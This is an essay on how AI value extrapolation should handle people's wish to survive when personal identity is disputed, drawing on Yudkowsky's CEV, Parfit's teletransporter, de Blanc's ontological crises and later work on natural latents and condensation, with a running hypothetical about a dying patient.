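# How value extrapolation should treat people's concern for their own survival when the metaphysics of persons is disputed

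## Value extrapolation and the wish to survive

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person or group would want if they knew more, had more time to think and understood themselves better. Some proposals for very capable AI would have a system act on those extrapolated wants instead of the instructions people give it or the wishes they now report. They do this because people often ask for the wrong thing by mistake, and a powerful system that took every request literally could do a great deal of harm.

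Nearly everyone wishes to go on living. People hold this wish together with some picture of what they are and what it would take for them still to exist tomorrow, and philosophers have argued about that since at least the 1690s without agreeing. If the usual picture is false, a system that asks what people would want if they knew better has to decide how to treat a wish they state in terms of that picture.

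### Fred and the diamond

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he is asking for box A.

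He describes what went wrong in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A. He will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for B. These descriptions agree in Fred's case, which is a large part of why the example persuades, but they may disagree when the wish is about survival.

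Extrapolation can also do more than fill in facts. The page on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, gives the example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would drop the campaign.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do this for all of humankind and act where the extrapolated wishes agree. He defines it in what he calls poetic terms, as our wish if we met certain conditions, and he glosses each phrase:

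- "knew more": the system corrects errors of fact, like Fred's about the boxes.
- "thought faster": this covers thinking better as well as longer. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- "were more the people we wished we were": how people would like to change counts too. Fred decides to murder Steve out of a hatred he hides from himself, while believing that hatred never justifies killing and hoping to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.
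- "had grown up farther together": the system models people in company, influencing one another, and not each alone in a padded cell.
- "converges rather than diverges": where the future hangs on decisions humanity has not yet made, the system keeps the options open.
- "cohere rather than interfere": it looks for agreement, and weighs how strong and how settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them.
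- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": it takes into account only those desires and traits that a person would want it to take into account.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, and warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005. In the essay, he lists "our wish to live" among the things the procedure would take into account. He also guesses at features of the far future that would horrify people today, such as everyone perhaps being uploaded (having their minds transferred to computers) "whether they like it or not". Whether compulsory uploading would respect or violate the wish to live depends on what it takes for a person to survive.

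### What it takes for a person to survive

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller who steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal carries the record to Mars in three minutes, and a machine there builds a matching brain and body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars, whom Parfit calls the Replica, has the traveller's memories and plans, and even the cut on his lip from shaving that morning. Some people think the traveller has made a very fast trip. Others think he died when he pressed the button, and that the Replica is someone else who wrongly believes he is the traveller.

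Parfit then changes the machine so that its scanner leaves the traveller's body whole but damages his heart. He has a few days left and can talk to his Replica by video. The Replica promises to love the traveller's wife, care for his children and finish his book, but the traveller finds this only a little consoling. It seems clear to him that he and the Replica are two different men and that he is about to die, though Parfit goes on to argue that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

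The dispute concerns *numerical* identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Painting one of them red changes how it looks, but it is still the same ball. The traveller and the Replica are exactly alike, and the dispute is over whether they are one person. People usually have numerical identity in mind when they hope to be alive next year. A man can say that marriage will make him a different person, meaning that his character will change, and still expect to survive.

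One family of answers is psychological. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having a belief or desire. It comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. He needs both notions because identity is transitive (if X is Y and Y is Z, then X is Z) and strong connectedness is not. A woman of eighty may have few direct links to herself at twenty, but she has thousands to herself yesterday, had as many then to herself the day before, and so on, which makes her psychologically continuous with herself at twenty.

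On what Parfit calls the Psychological Criterion, X today is the same person as Y in the past if and only if X is psychologically continuous with Y, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched to link Y with two people at once. The traveller dies in the cubicle if the right kind of cause must be the normal one, which includes the survival of the brain, but he arrives on Mars if any reliable cause is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* records the same disagreement over whether a person could move to another body by having the contents of one brain copied into another, which Sydney Shoemaker accepts and Peter Unger denies.

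Both versions are forms of reductionism, the view that a person's persistence consists only in physical and psychological facts. Parfit compares persons with clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, the question may have no answer. Someone who knows who met, when, and under what rules would still know everything there is to know about the matter. A reductionist thinks the question "Will that person be me?" can be empty in the same way.

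On the further-fact view, someone who knew only the continuities could still be missing the answer. Whether a future person is you is a fact beyond them, most often the persistence of a soul, and people who hold this view generally expect the answer to be a plain yes or no. (Parfit himself reserves the name for those who believe in such a fact without believing in souls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) speaks of a further fact in both cases.)

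According to the biological view, or animalism, each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. Its defenders disagree about whether life processes such as metabolism and breathing must continue, or only enough of the body's organised structure. Parfit's first scanner ends both. Philosophers usually count the view as reductionist because it explains our persistence by ordinary facts about an organism and needs no soul. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) points out, it implies that a person choosing between teletransportation and annihilation has no self-interested reason to prefer teletransportation. Not everyone who thinks we are animals accepts reductionism. In *Reduce, Reuse, or Recycle?*, Skrzypek defends a position in the tradition of Aquinas on which a human animal has an immaterial soul that grounds her identity over time.

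| What your persistence consists in | Reductionist? | Is the Replica you? |
|---|---|---|
| A soul or other further fact | No | Only if that fact holds; copying the cells does not ensure it |
| The life or structure of one organism | Usually yes | No |
| Enough of the same living brain | Yes | No |
| Psychological continuity with its normal cause | Yes | No |
| Psychological continuity with any reliable cause | Yes | Yes, if there is only one |

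So the dispute has more than two sides, and becoming a reductionist does not by itself commit anyone to stepping into the cubicle. What survival consists in and what there is reason to care about are also separate questions, and people can combine their answers in ways the table does not show. For example, a person might think that the Replica would be somebody else and still not mind. Eric Olson, a leading defender of the biological view, allows that our practical concern for the future may follow psychological continuity even though our identity follows the organism.

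### Maria

Suppose a woman, Maria, is dying and says "I don't want to die". If someone asked what she means by "I", she would say that she is a soul, or that she is this living body; she has never had to choose. The AI system in charge of her care has the task of doing what people would want on reflection. It can keep treating her, with poor odds of success, or it can scan her, which would destroy her brain and body but allow it to build a healthy replica with all her memories and her whole character.

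A system that preserves Maria's concern for survival takes the wish to be only about her, so it tries to keep her alive. It does not count the replica as a success. Unless it had good grounds for thinking that Maria herself would wake up, it would treat the scan, like the disease, as a threat to her survival.

If the system revises the wish, it reasons that what Maria calls survival was never anything more than certain continuities, and that she would want those if she understood this. Its decision then depends on which continuities it aims at. If it aims at psychological continuity, the scan gives her almost everything, while a few more weeks in bed give her very little. A system aiming at physical continuity would leave the scanner off.

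A system that defers to Maria explains the scan and the arguments to her and asks whether she wants to be scanned. She listens and answers that the woman who walked out of the hospital would be someone else. The system then does not scan her, even if it predicts that ten years of studying philosophy would have changed her mind.

So far, preserving the concern for survival and deferring to the person lead to the same treatment. They lead to different treatment if the man in the next room has read Parfit, agrees with him, and asks for the scan. A system that defers to him goes ahead, while one that preserves the concern for survival still has to consider whether he will survive it.

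The system cannot simply give Maria what she would want if she knew more, as a friend would give Fred box B, because people disagree about what she does not know. Everybody agrees about what Fred does not know, anyone can open the boxes, and Fred would accept what he saw. No observation would settle Maria's case in the same way. Suppose the scan goes ahead, and a woman wakes up, remembers the hospital and says she is glad she did it. All the views lead us to expect this, so it is not evidence for any of them. Fred's disappointment and later regret were good signs that his friend had failed him. The woman's lack of regret does not show that the system served Maria well, because the views disagree about whether she is Maria.

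Philosophers disagree about what a better-informed Maria would know. A reductionist of Parfit's kind would say that she would know how the scanner works and which memories and traits carry over, and that there is nothing more to know. A believer in souls would say that this leaves out the one fact she was asking about. An animalist would say that these facts already answer her question, since the organism dies. To model a fully informed Maria, the system has to treat one of these views as something she knows, and none of them is a safe default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have favoured some psychological view, but there is no consensus, or even a dominant position, on the underlying question of what kind of thing we are.

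Perhaps a system much better at philosophy than we are could settle that. Suppose it does, and Maria comes to believe, correctly, that reductionism is true. She still has to work out what to want. On what Parfit calls the Moderate Claim, psychological continuity and connectedness give her a reason for special concern about a future person, so she has reason to welcome the replica. On his Extreme Claim, only a further fact could justify such concern, so without one she has no special reason to fear her death or to want the scan. Parfit thought a person could defensibly accept or deny either claim. Maria might also accept reductionism completely and still want this organism to live.

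Fred wanted box A only because he thought the diamond was in it. People who would revise Maria's wish to survive think she wants survival in the same way, because her memories, character and attachments normally come with it, and she can now have these by other means. People who would preserve the wish think she wants survival itself, as Fred wanted the diamond. For them, offering Maria the replica is like offering Fred a stone that no jeweller could tell from his grandmother's, when he wanted his grandmother's.

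One could run the extrapolation and see what Maria ends up wanting. Yudkowsky does something similar with Fred, who hopes to outgrow hatred and pictures this as becoming a celestial being of pure energy, a myth among his people. In Yudkowsky's telling, Fred's wish to be free of hatred grows stronger even after he stops believing the myth. Maria's wish to survive might outlast her belief in a soul in the same way, or it might fade. But a predicted change of mind is not always a correction. The LessWrong page distinguishes valid arguments from arguments that merely change our minds, and mentions patterns of rotating spirals that could in effect hack a human brain. Maria and a convinced reductionist would probably disagree about whether a long course of thought experiments about scanners is more like opening the box or more like watching the spirals. CEV's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that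 extrapolated" makes the answer depend on Maria's own wishes, and she may well want the system to correct her about medicine but leave alone how much she minds dying.

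## Moving a value about persons into a world model without basic persons

The AI system in charge of Maria's care might model the hospital as cells, molecules, or something physicists have yet to describe. Such a model can be very accurate and still contain no persons as basic items, so the system cannot simply look up which outcomes Maria hopes for. Someone or some procedure has to connect her wish to the model's terms.

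Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology, in his sense, is its model of what exists and how those things behave. His example is a machine that is taught classical physics and given the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its goal no longer identifies any states as good.

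One way around the problem is to define goals over the agent's perceptions, since its possible inputs stay the same whatever theory it holds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build a machine care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. It would not help Maria much either, because if she wants certain future experiences, she still has to specify whose they should be, and AIXI's design takes for granted which channel belongs to the agent.

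### Matching two models

De Blanc works with an old model $O_0$ and a new one $O_1$, each with a finite list of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state, and that state produces an observation. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another table, $A$, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same actions and observations.

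The agent's utility function $U$ gives a number to every old state. To value new states, it needs a map $\phi$ from $O_1$ back to $O_0$. The map is stochastic, so it may send a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The translated utility function is the composite $U\circ\phi$:

$$(U\circ\phi)(s)=\sum_{t}\phi(t\mid s)\,U(t)$$

In words: take a new state $s$, find which old states $t$ it corresponds to and how strongly, and average their old values.

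The result then depends on the choice of $\phi$. De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from labels, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly be one. He defends this last requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. Because labels don't count, calling a state "same person" has no effect on $\phi$, which depends only on what leads to the state, what follows from it and what an observer would see.

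To measure how close a map comes to an isomorphism, he adds a second map $\phi^{-1}$ from old states to new (not necessarily a true inverse, despite the symbol) and chooses the pair that minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the tables. It measures how badly someone does who predicts with the second distribution when the first is correct, and it is zero when the two agree. For the first term, translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, translate the prediction back, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly. The third term does the same in the other direction, and the other two compare predicted observations. (The formula as the paper prints it has observation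 terms whose dimensions do not match; this version follows the paper's description in words.)

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. Most people would expect it to keep heading for the right end. A weaker case could be made for the spot one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

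His program improved the maps by hill climbing, making small changes that lowered the score. It reached several different answers, and he reports the best of ten runs. In that run, $\phi$ maps each new end to the matching old end, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle location between the old second and third, with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. So $U\circ\phi$ is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

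The answer is so clear-cut partly because of the agent's goal. If the agent had wanted to be in the second location from the left, $U\circ\phi$ would have given the new middle location a value of about a half, although no old location had that value. De Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the old locations, where even the inner ones return to themselves about 85% of the time, but the new middle location does so only about 28% of the time.

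He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models of this kind, and the search becomes intractable when they are large. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, or an agent that gets new sensors. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values in a new ontology, which might help people build agents that serve those values.

### Original, duplicate and dead

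The corridor has no persons in it, but an invented example of about the same size can show what the method would do with Maria's wish. Her old model has three states. *Same person* is worth 100 to her. *Mere duplicate* is worth 10, because a duplicate could at least look after her children. *Dead*, with no duplicate, is worth 0. Medical care has a one-in-five chance of saving her, and the scan is certain to produce a healthy replica.

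Suppose first that the new model describes bodies and records whether each one came from a scan. Its states are a living body that never went through the scanner, a living body built from a scan, and no living body. Each corresponds to a state in the old model, so the old distinction between originals and duplicates carries over. De Blanc's criterion matches the states without using their labels, because a scan turns an original into a duplicate and nothing reverses this.

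Now suppose the new model describes the living body in the same detail but leaves out where it came from, so the original and the replica become one state. The map has to assign that state to *same person* with probability $p$ and to *mere duplicate* with probability $1-p$, which makes it worth $v = 100p + 10(1-p)$.

| New model | Worth of the original | Worth of the replica | Expected value of care | Value of the scan | What the system does |
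|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records scans | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 | Cares for her |
| Leaves scans out | $v$ | $v$ | $v/5$ | $v$ | Scans her |

Once the model has merged the two states, the scan is five times as good as care whenever $v$ is above zero, so the exact value of $v$ doesn't affect the choice. Maria's values have not changed, and nobody has argued for reductionism, but the system now treats her as if she believed that any reliable copy is as good as survival.

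The number does matter when the system weighs Maria's life against other things, but the criterion makes it depend on how the programmer divides up the actions. Suppose, leaving her illness aside, that the agent has three actions: *care* leaves everyone as they are, *scan* turns any living woman into a duplicate, and *stop* leaves nobody alive. The criterion penalises $\phi$ for each entry in the old tables that the merged state blurs. One such entry leads to *same person*: an original who receives care. Three lead to *mere duplicate*: an original who goes through the scanner, a duplicate who receives care, and a duplicate who goes through the scanner. The best $p$ therefore minimises $-\log p - 3\log(1-p)$, which gives $p = 1/4$ and $v = 32.5$. If a programmer splits *care* into care with the radio on and care with the radio off, $p$ rises to 1/3 and $v$ to 40, even though the radio should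 not affect how much a living woman is worth to Maria.

A system could merge the two states without anyone intending it. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that reducing a world model amounts to merging states that produce the same outputs and have the same probabilities of leading to the same groups of states. Maria and her replica fit that description in the example, so a designer who wanted a compact model for prediction would merge them. In a real hospital they would fit it less well, because the scanner keeps a log and the replica may lack Maria's fillings. A model that had to predict the log or the fillings would keep the two states separate.

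A more detailed model can include intermediate states that are hard to value. Suppose the machine replaces half of Maria's brain cells and leaves the rest. Like the middle of the longer corridor, this state lies between two old ones, and weighting their values equally gives 55. That is the right value for a gamble with an even chance that the resulting person is Maria or somebody else. Someone who believes in souls may see the replacement as such a gamble. Parfit, who compared persons with clubs, would deny that there has to be a hidden fact about which of the two outcomes occurred.

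A neat match also doesn't show that the procedure has found what Maria meant. If by *same person* she meant that her soul would still be there, the first new model pairs the presence of her soul with a body that never went through a scanner, only because the two play the same part in predicting what happens. She might accept that pairing, or she might reject it because she thinks souls can follow a scan.

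### Patching the everyday model

In 2012, the computer engineer Wei Dai applied the idea of an ontological crisis to human beings. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. In its model of the world, everyday objects, people and pets are basic items, and its goals refer to them. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes.

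He thought people were in a similar position, because everyday human models treat Self, Other People and Dumb Matter as basic. A human can be selfish just by treating the thing labelled "self" differently from the rest, but an AI that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

People who learn physics do not crash, though. Wei Dai's explanation is that they never translate their values. They keep the everyday model and add rules that use physics in the few places where it helps, so they never have to decide which pattern of particles they are. A doctor can know a good deal about heart chemistry and still ask whether the patient is alive in the ordinary sense. Wei Dai doubted that patching would still work once people could copy and merge minds, when even counting votes would be hard. Maria's scanner is enough to cause trouble, because the doctor would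 need a rule for whether the woman who wakes up is the same self, and neither physics nor the everyday model supplies one.

He also worried that there might be no good translation. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a translation to follow from some principle. But evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, so perhaps no principle fits it. If so, he thought, some feelings of nihilism would be legitimate. The example of people who lose their faith in God and rebuild their lives did not reassure him, because a world without gods still has selves, other people and matter.

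One reader replied that the problem has, if anything, too many solutions. If the only requirement is that the robot keep collecting change in its old surroundings, a great many translations satisfy it. The reader doubted that adding requirements would ever rule out all of them, unless one requirement was that the translation be unique.

The reader seems to be right about survival. In nearly all of ordinary life, the same organism, the same brain and psychological continuity go together, so translations based on any of them agree about almost everyone who has ever lived. This agreement is a good answer to the nihilist, because it leaves plenty to care about, but it doesn't do much to answer the complaint about arbitrariness, since two translations can agree about every day of Maria's life so far and still disagree about whether she is about to die.

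Wei Dai made a similar point with apples. People usually don't need to decide whether a marble apple or one in a virtual reality counts as an apple, but someone whose values mention apples does. Another reader suggested asking why one cares about a thing until one reaches something with a clear physical counterpart, then settling any remaining ties by one's other values, such as elegance. If Maria says she wants to live for her children's sake, this questioning tends to favour the replica. If she says only that she does not want to die, the questioning stops there, and elegance is an odd basis for deciding whether to step into a scanner.

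It also matters whether the things in the old model turn out to be unreal or merely not basic. Coins are made of particles, so a wish for coins can be restated as a wish about particles, which some writers call rescuing the value. If there are no souls, a wish about a soul can't be restated this way, because there is nothing that souls are made of. Maria has never settled whether her wish to survive is about a soul or a body, so it could be of either kind.

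A bolder reply was that values never become undefined, because people's brains already take in the world, form an everyday picture of it and react to that picture. Described physically, this process maps states of the world to judgements, so it is $U\circ\phi$ again, with perception in place of $\phi$. Wei Dai answered that he could not see what process would take an arbitrary possible state of the world as input. The reply also does not settle which of a person's reactions expresses their values. Maria's husband might welcome the woman who leaves the hospital if he knew nothing of the scan, but grieve if someone had told him about it.

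### Giving "I survive" a value of its own

The robot crashes because its utility function must take complete physical descriptions as input. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that rational agents need no such function. He rejects a view he calls reductive utility, on which each possible world is a physical configuration of the universe and preferences are a computable function from worlds to numbers. If the universe consists of quarks and someone cares about beauty, the function must be able to detect beauty from a description of the quarks.

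He prefers decision theorists Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events. An event can be anything the agent can think about, and it need not be built from complete worlds. Tables are no less basic than quarks, because the agent infers both from experience. The values only have to be coherent, which means the value of an event must equal the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific events it divides into.

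Maria could apply Demski's essay to her own survival, though survival is not its subject. "I survive" keeps its value of 100 whatever physicists discover, and she never has to define it in terms of cells. She does need a probability $p$ that she survives if the system scans her. The scan is then worth $100p + 10(1-p)$. This is the same expression as for the merged state, except that $p$ now comes from Maria and not from the number of things one can do with a radio.

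This is an improvement, but no observation would help her set $p$. A believer in souls can still treat $p$ as uncertainty about a fact. On Parfit's view no such fact remains, so her $p$ would be a decision about how to use the word "I", even though it would look like a belief.

A review posted beneath *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* objects on technical grounds that the framework gives only "some hint of a solution" to the problem of changing ontologies. Someone would still have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, and how observations change the value of those propositions. The reviewer thinks utility functions can be saved, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, another formal theory of agents, which keeps them but imposes some restrictions.

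### Which concepts carry over

More recent work starts from concepts and examines when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but explain them by different hidden quantities, or latents. Each agent's latent must fully explain how the two parts are related, so that the parts are independent given the latent. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

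They prove that she has the guarantee exactly when she can work out her latent from either part alone. The condition is necessary because Bob might use one of the parts as his latent. Temperature nearly meets this condition. You can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and given the temperature, distant chunks are roughly independent. So de Blanc's temperature-keeping machine could probably have carried its goal over to quantum physics.

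For Maria, let the two parts be what she does this week and what the woman in the hospital does next week. Memories and character carry over fairly well, since a week in someone's company reveals a lot about them. Whether next week's woman is Maria or a replica carries over badly, because the woman's behaviour doesn't reveal it. The result changes with other observables. The scanner's log and the hospital's bill would each show that a scan took place, so this fact can carry over too. A further fact that leaves no trace anywhere is not guaranteed to carry over.

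This favours the reductionist's ingredients, but only to a limited extent. The theorem covers agents who already agree about what they will observe, and some sets of observables have no natural latent. A particular Bob could still believe in souls and be right. Both the psychological and the physical facts about Maria can carry over, so someone still has to say which of them her wish is about.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation leads to a similar kind of agreement by another route. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Each notebook at the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any question a visitor asks. The aim is for the clerk to carry as little text as possible. Material that several questions share goes into its own notebook, and these shared notebooks act as concepts. Eisenstat proved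 that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the answers to the same questions must approximately correspond. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case.

The agreement holds for a given list of questions. If visitors only ask what the patient remembers and how she takes her tea, one set of notebooks is enough for both Maria and her replica. If they also ask whether her body came out of the scanner, the clerk needs to record that too. Perfect condensation is not always possible, and the theory does not account for the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks.

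Concepts in two schemes may also fail to match one to one. According to *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 research agenda, a one-to-one match requires well-separated concepts. Otherwise a concept in one scheme may correspond to a small group of concepts in the other, much as two people might cut the same random walk into stretches at different points. The agenda calls for less artificial examples to test this on. Persons might be a hard example, because moods, phases and lifelong traits overlap. Two good models of Maria could divide her life differently without either having a single item that stands for her.

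*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes concepts as splitting, merging and changing names as people revise their explanations, partly to predict more. In a world with scanners, "same person" could easily split into "same organism" and "psychologically continuous", because the two would differ often enough to be worth predicting separately. But better prediction would not show which of the two should replace "same person" in the wish to survive.

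London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, deal with values directly. They extend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to an agent who takes a coarse option $A$ and, on reflection, sees two ways it could come about. An arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange, for instance, may notice that one wants the seeds and the other the rind, so that some ways of dividing it are much better than others. London and Mohseni require that

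$$U_0(A)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\,]$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values the agent will give to the two finer options and $q$ is the probability of the first, given $A$. The present value of an option must equal the value the agent expects it to have after more thought. Otherwise she already has a reason to change it.

Suppose Maria assigns a value of 55 to "a woman with my memories leaves the hospital", and then notices that the woman is equally likely to be her or a replica. After reflection, she might settle on 100 for herself and 10 for the replica, or on 55 for each. Both pairs average 55, so the requirement constrains what she expects from reflection without determining which pair she settles on.

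London and Mohseni also prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values before choosing has positive expected utility, because an agent who has split one option into two can pick the better one. This is a reason for the system to let Maria think about replicas before anyone switches on the scanner, and to represent the original and the replica separately in its model while she does. But the theorem covers only changes that specify an agent's existing commitments more precisely, which London and Mohseni distinguish from experiences that transform her preferences. Those who would revise Maria's wish think that a reductionist Maria would have worked out what she wanted all along, while those who would preserve it think she would have come to want something else, in which case the theorem gives her no reason to seek that change.

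## The case for preserving concern for survival

Anyone who would preserve Maria's wish to survive has to explain why it should be kept even if the view of persons she uses to state it is rejected. Some people accept that persons are made of parts and think persons are no less valuable for that. The philosopher Mark Johnston, one of Parfit's main critics, argues that the wish never depended on Maria's view of persons, so rejecting that view is no reason to give up the wish. Others think the view, or something close to it, is true.

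### Warmth and moving particles

In the Arbital essay *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to be made of Y, people should by default feel about Y the way they felt about X. Similarly, astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Yudkowsky means his rule as advice, not as a description of what people do.

Yudkowsky's example is a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world outside them to be warm, much as people want their friends to be happy and not just seem happy. Then scientists prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy. One member pictures tiny objects bumping about, gets no lovely feeling from the picture, and concludes in horror that heat doesn't exist. Another concludes that heat was moving particles all along and that the bathwater is as warm as ever, and tries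 to attach the old feelings to the new picture. Yudkowsky calls this a rescue. He insists that it is not a lesser substitute for what the species valued, because the water really does contain heat.

He thinks the horrified reaction relies on an unstated value judgment, that only the basic ingredients of the universe are worth caring about. The scientists showed only that heat is not one of those ingredients. The missing feeling is unsurprising, because the species was born with emotions that respond to its everyday picture of the world, not to physics.

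The essay covers moral responsibility, happiness and rightness but not survival, so applying it to Maria is a natural step beyond what Yudkowsky wrote. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit describes his own future death as the fact that, after a certain time, no thoughts or experiences will be directly causally related to his brain or connected in certain ways to his present experiences. He writes that, when redescribed this way, his death "seems to disappear". Someone who accepts the point about warmth would expect this, because describing death as a change in causal relations between experiences doesn't frighten people, just as describing something in terms of particles doesn't make them feel warm. In neither case does the lack of feeling show that there is nothing to care about.

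Yudkowsky argues for rescuing a value rather than dropping it by comparing three agents. The first is confused. It still has its feelings about warmth but can't fit them to the physics, and it wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased those feelings and doesn't want them back. The third values disordered kinetic energy as it used to value warmth. The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so a desire for coherence gives the confused agent no reason to choose one over the other. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the confused agent's own intuitions, on which it does not seem very sensible to end up valuing nothing. He accepts that this would not move an agent that had already dropped the value, just as a case for valuing paperclips would not move people.

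Real people rarely reach either consistent state. In the comments on Kaj_Sotala's LessWrong post *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity* (2013), one reader reported being much less afraid of dying since giving up the idea of subjective expectation (expecting future experiences as one's own), but admitted that some more emotional parts of their mind still didn't want anyone to die. Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that humans can't rewrite themselves, because a person who has been talked out of a value still has the feelings behind it and can return to it. A simulated Maria might not have this protection. If a system models her as fully convinced that survival doesn't matter, it may delete the feelings that would have made the real Maria change her mind again.

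This is a good reply to someone who thinks that Maria has no reason to fear death if there are no souls. It is less useful against someone who would revise her wish, because that person also claims to be rescuing it. Elithrion, another reader of Kaj_Sotala's post, called reductionism an "ontology shift" that leaves most outcomes the same. Elithrion suggested redefining death as the end of a particular optimization process (roughly, a process that steers the world towards certain outcomes) and adding a reference to physical continuity "if you care about" that. Whether to scan Maria depends on whether the definition includes physical continuity.

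### Rewinding past a false theory

Suppose a member of the warmth-loving species believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and came to think that caloric was the good thing about heat. When it learns that there is no such fluid, it could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that. Yudkowsky thinks it would do better to go back to the feelings it had before it heard of caloric and attach those to moving particles. He calls this rewinding. A person who believed that goodness is whatever God commands, and then lost their faith, could likewise go back to the moral feelings they had before adopting that theory.

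If Maria's belief in a soul is like the belief in caloric, the system should rewind it. She was presumably afraid of dying before anyone told her about souls, and that fear can apply to whatever living and dying turn out to be. The system should not look for the nearest thing to a soul. Choosing the scanner's record of her brain because it has almost no weight and can move from one body to another would be like choosing electricity to replace caloric.

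Maria's other answer, that she is this living body, contains no obvious factual mistake. Her case is closer to that of Yudkowsky's Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that her property is made of atoms, some of which she keeps exchanging with the air. Alice may say that people can own atoms. She can restate her whole theory in terms of physics, and might not find it helpful if a system discarded the theory and started again from her raw feelings. Maria could likewise restate her view that she is an organism in terms of physics.

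Maria's belief in a soul may also be partly inborn, not just a theory that somebody taught her. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit holds that most people have strong false beliefs about their continued existence, even if they are not aware of them. In *The unimportance of identity*, he suggests that many people who deny having a soul still react to imaginary cases as if their survival had to be all or nothing. If that sense of an indivisible self is inborn, there is no earlier state to rewind Maria to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens in this position, who were born feeling that right is whatever an all-knowing Hive Queen commands. When they find out that she doesn't know everything, they might accept commands from a queen who knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. Maria could likewise accept that survival comes in degrees, or she could want the system to keep her out of situations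 where her survival would be a matter of degree.

Maria may also care only about the persistence of her soul. Arbital introduces extrapolated volition with the question of whether you should bring someone lemonade if they want orange juice and there is none in the fridge. If there are no souls, then a recovered patient and a replica are both substitutes for what Maria wanted, as lemonade is for orange juice. We could test whether her soul is all she cares about by asking if she would still take her medicine after becoming convinced that she had no soul. If she would, she already wanted something besides its persistence.

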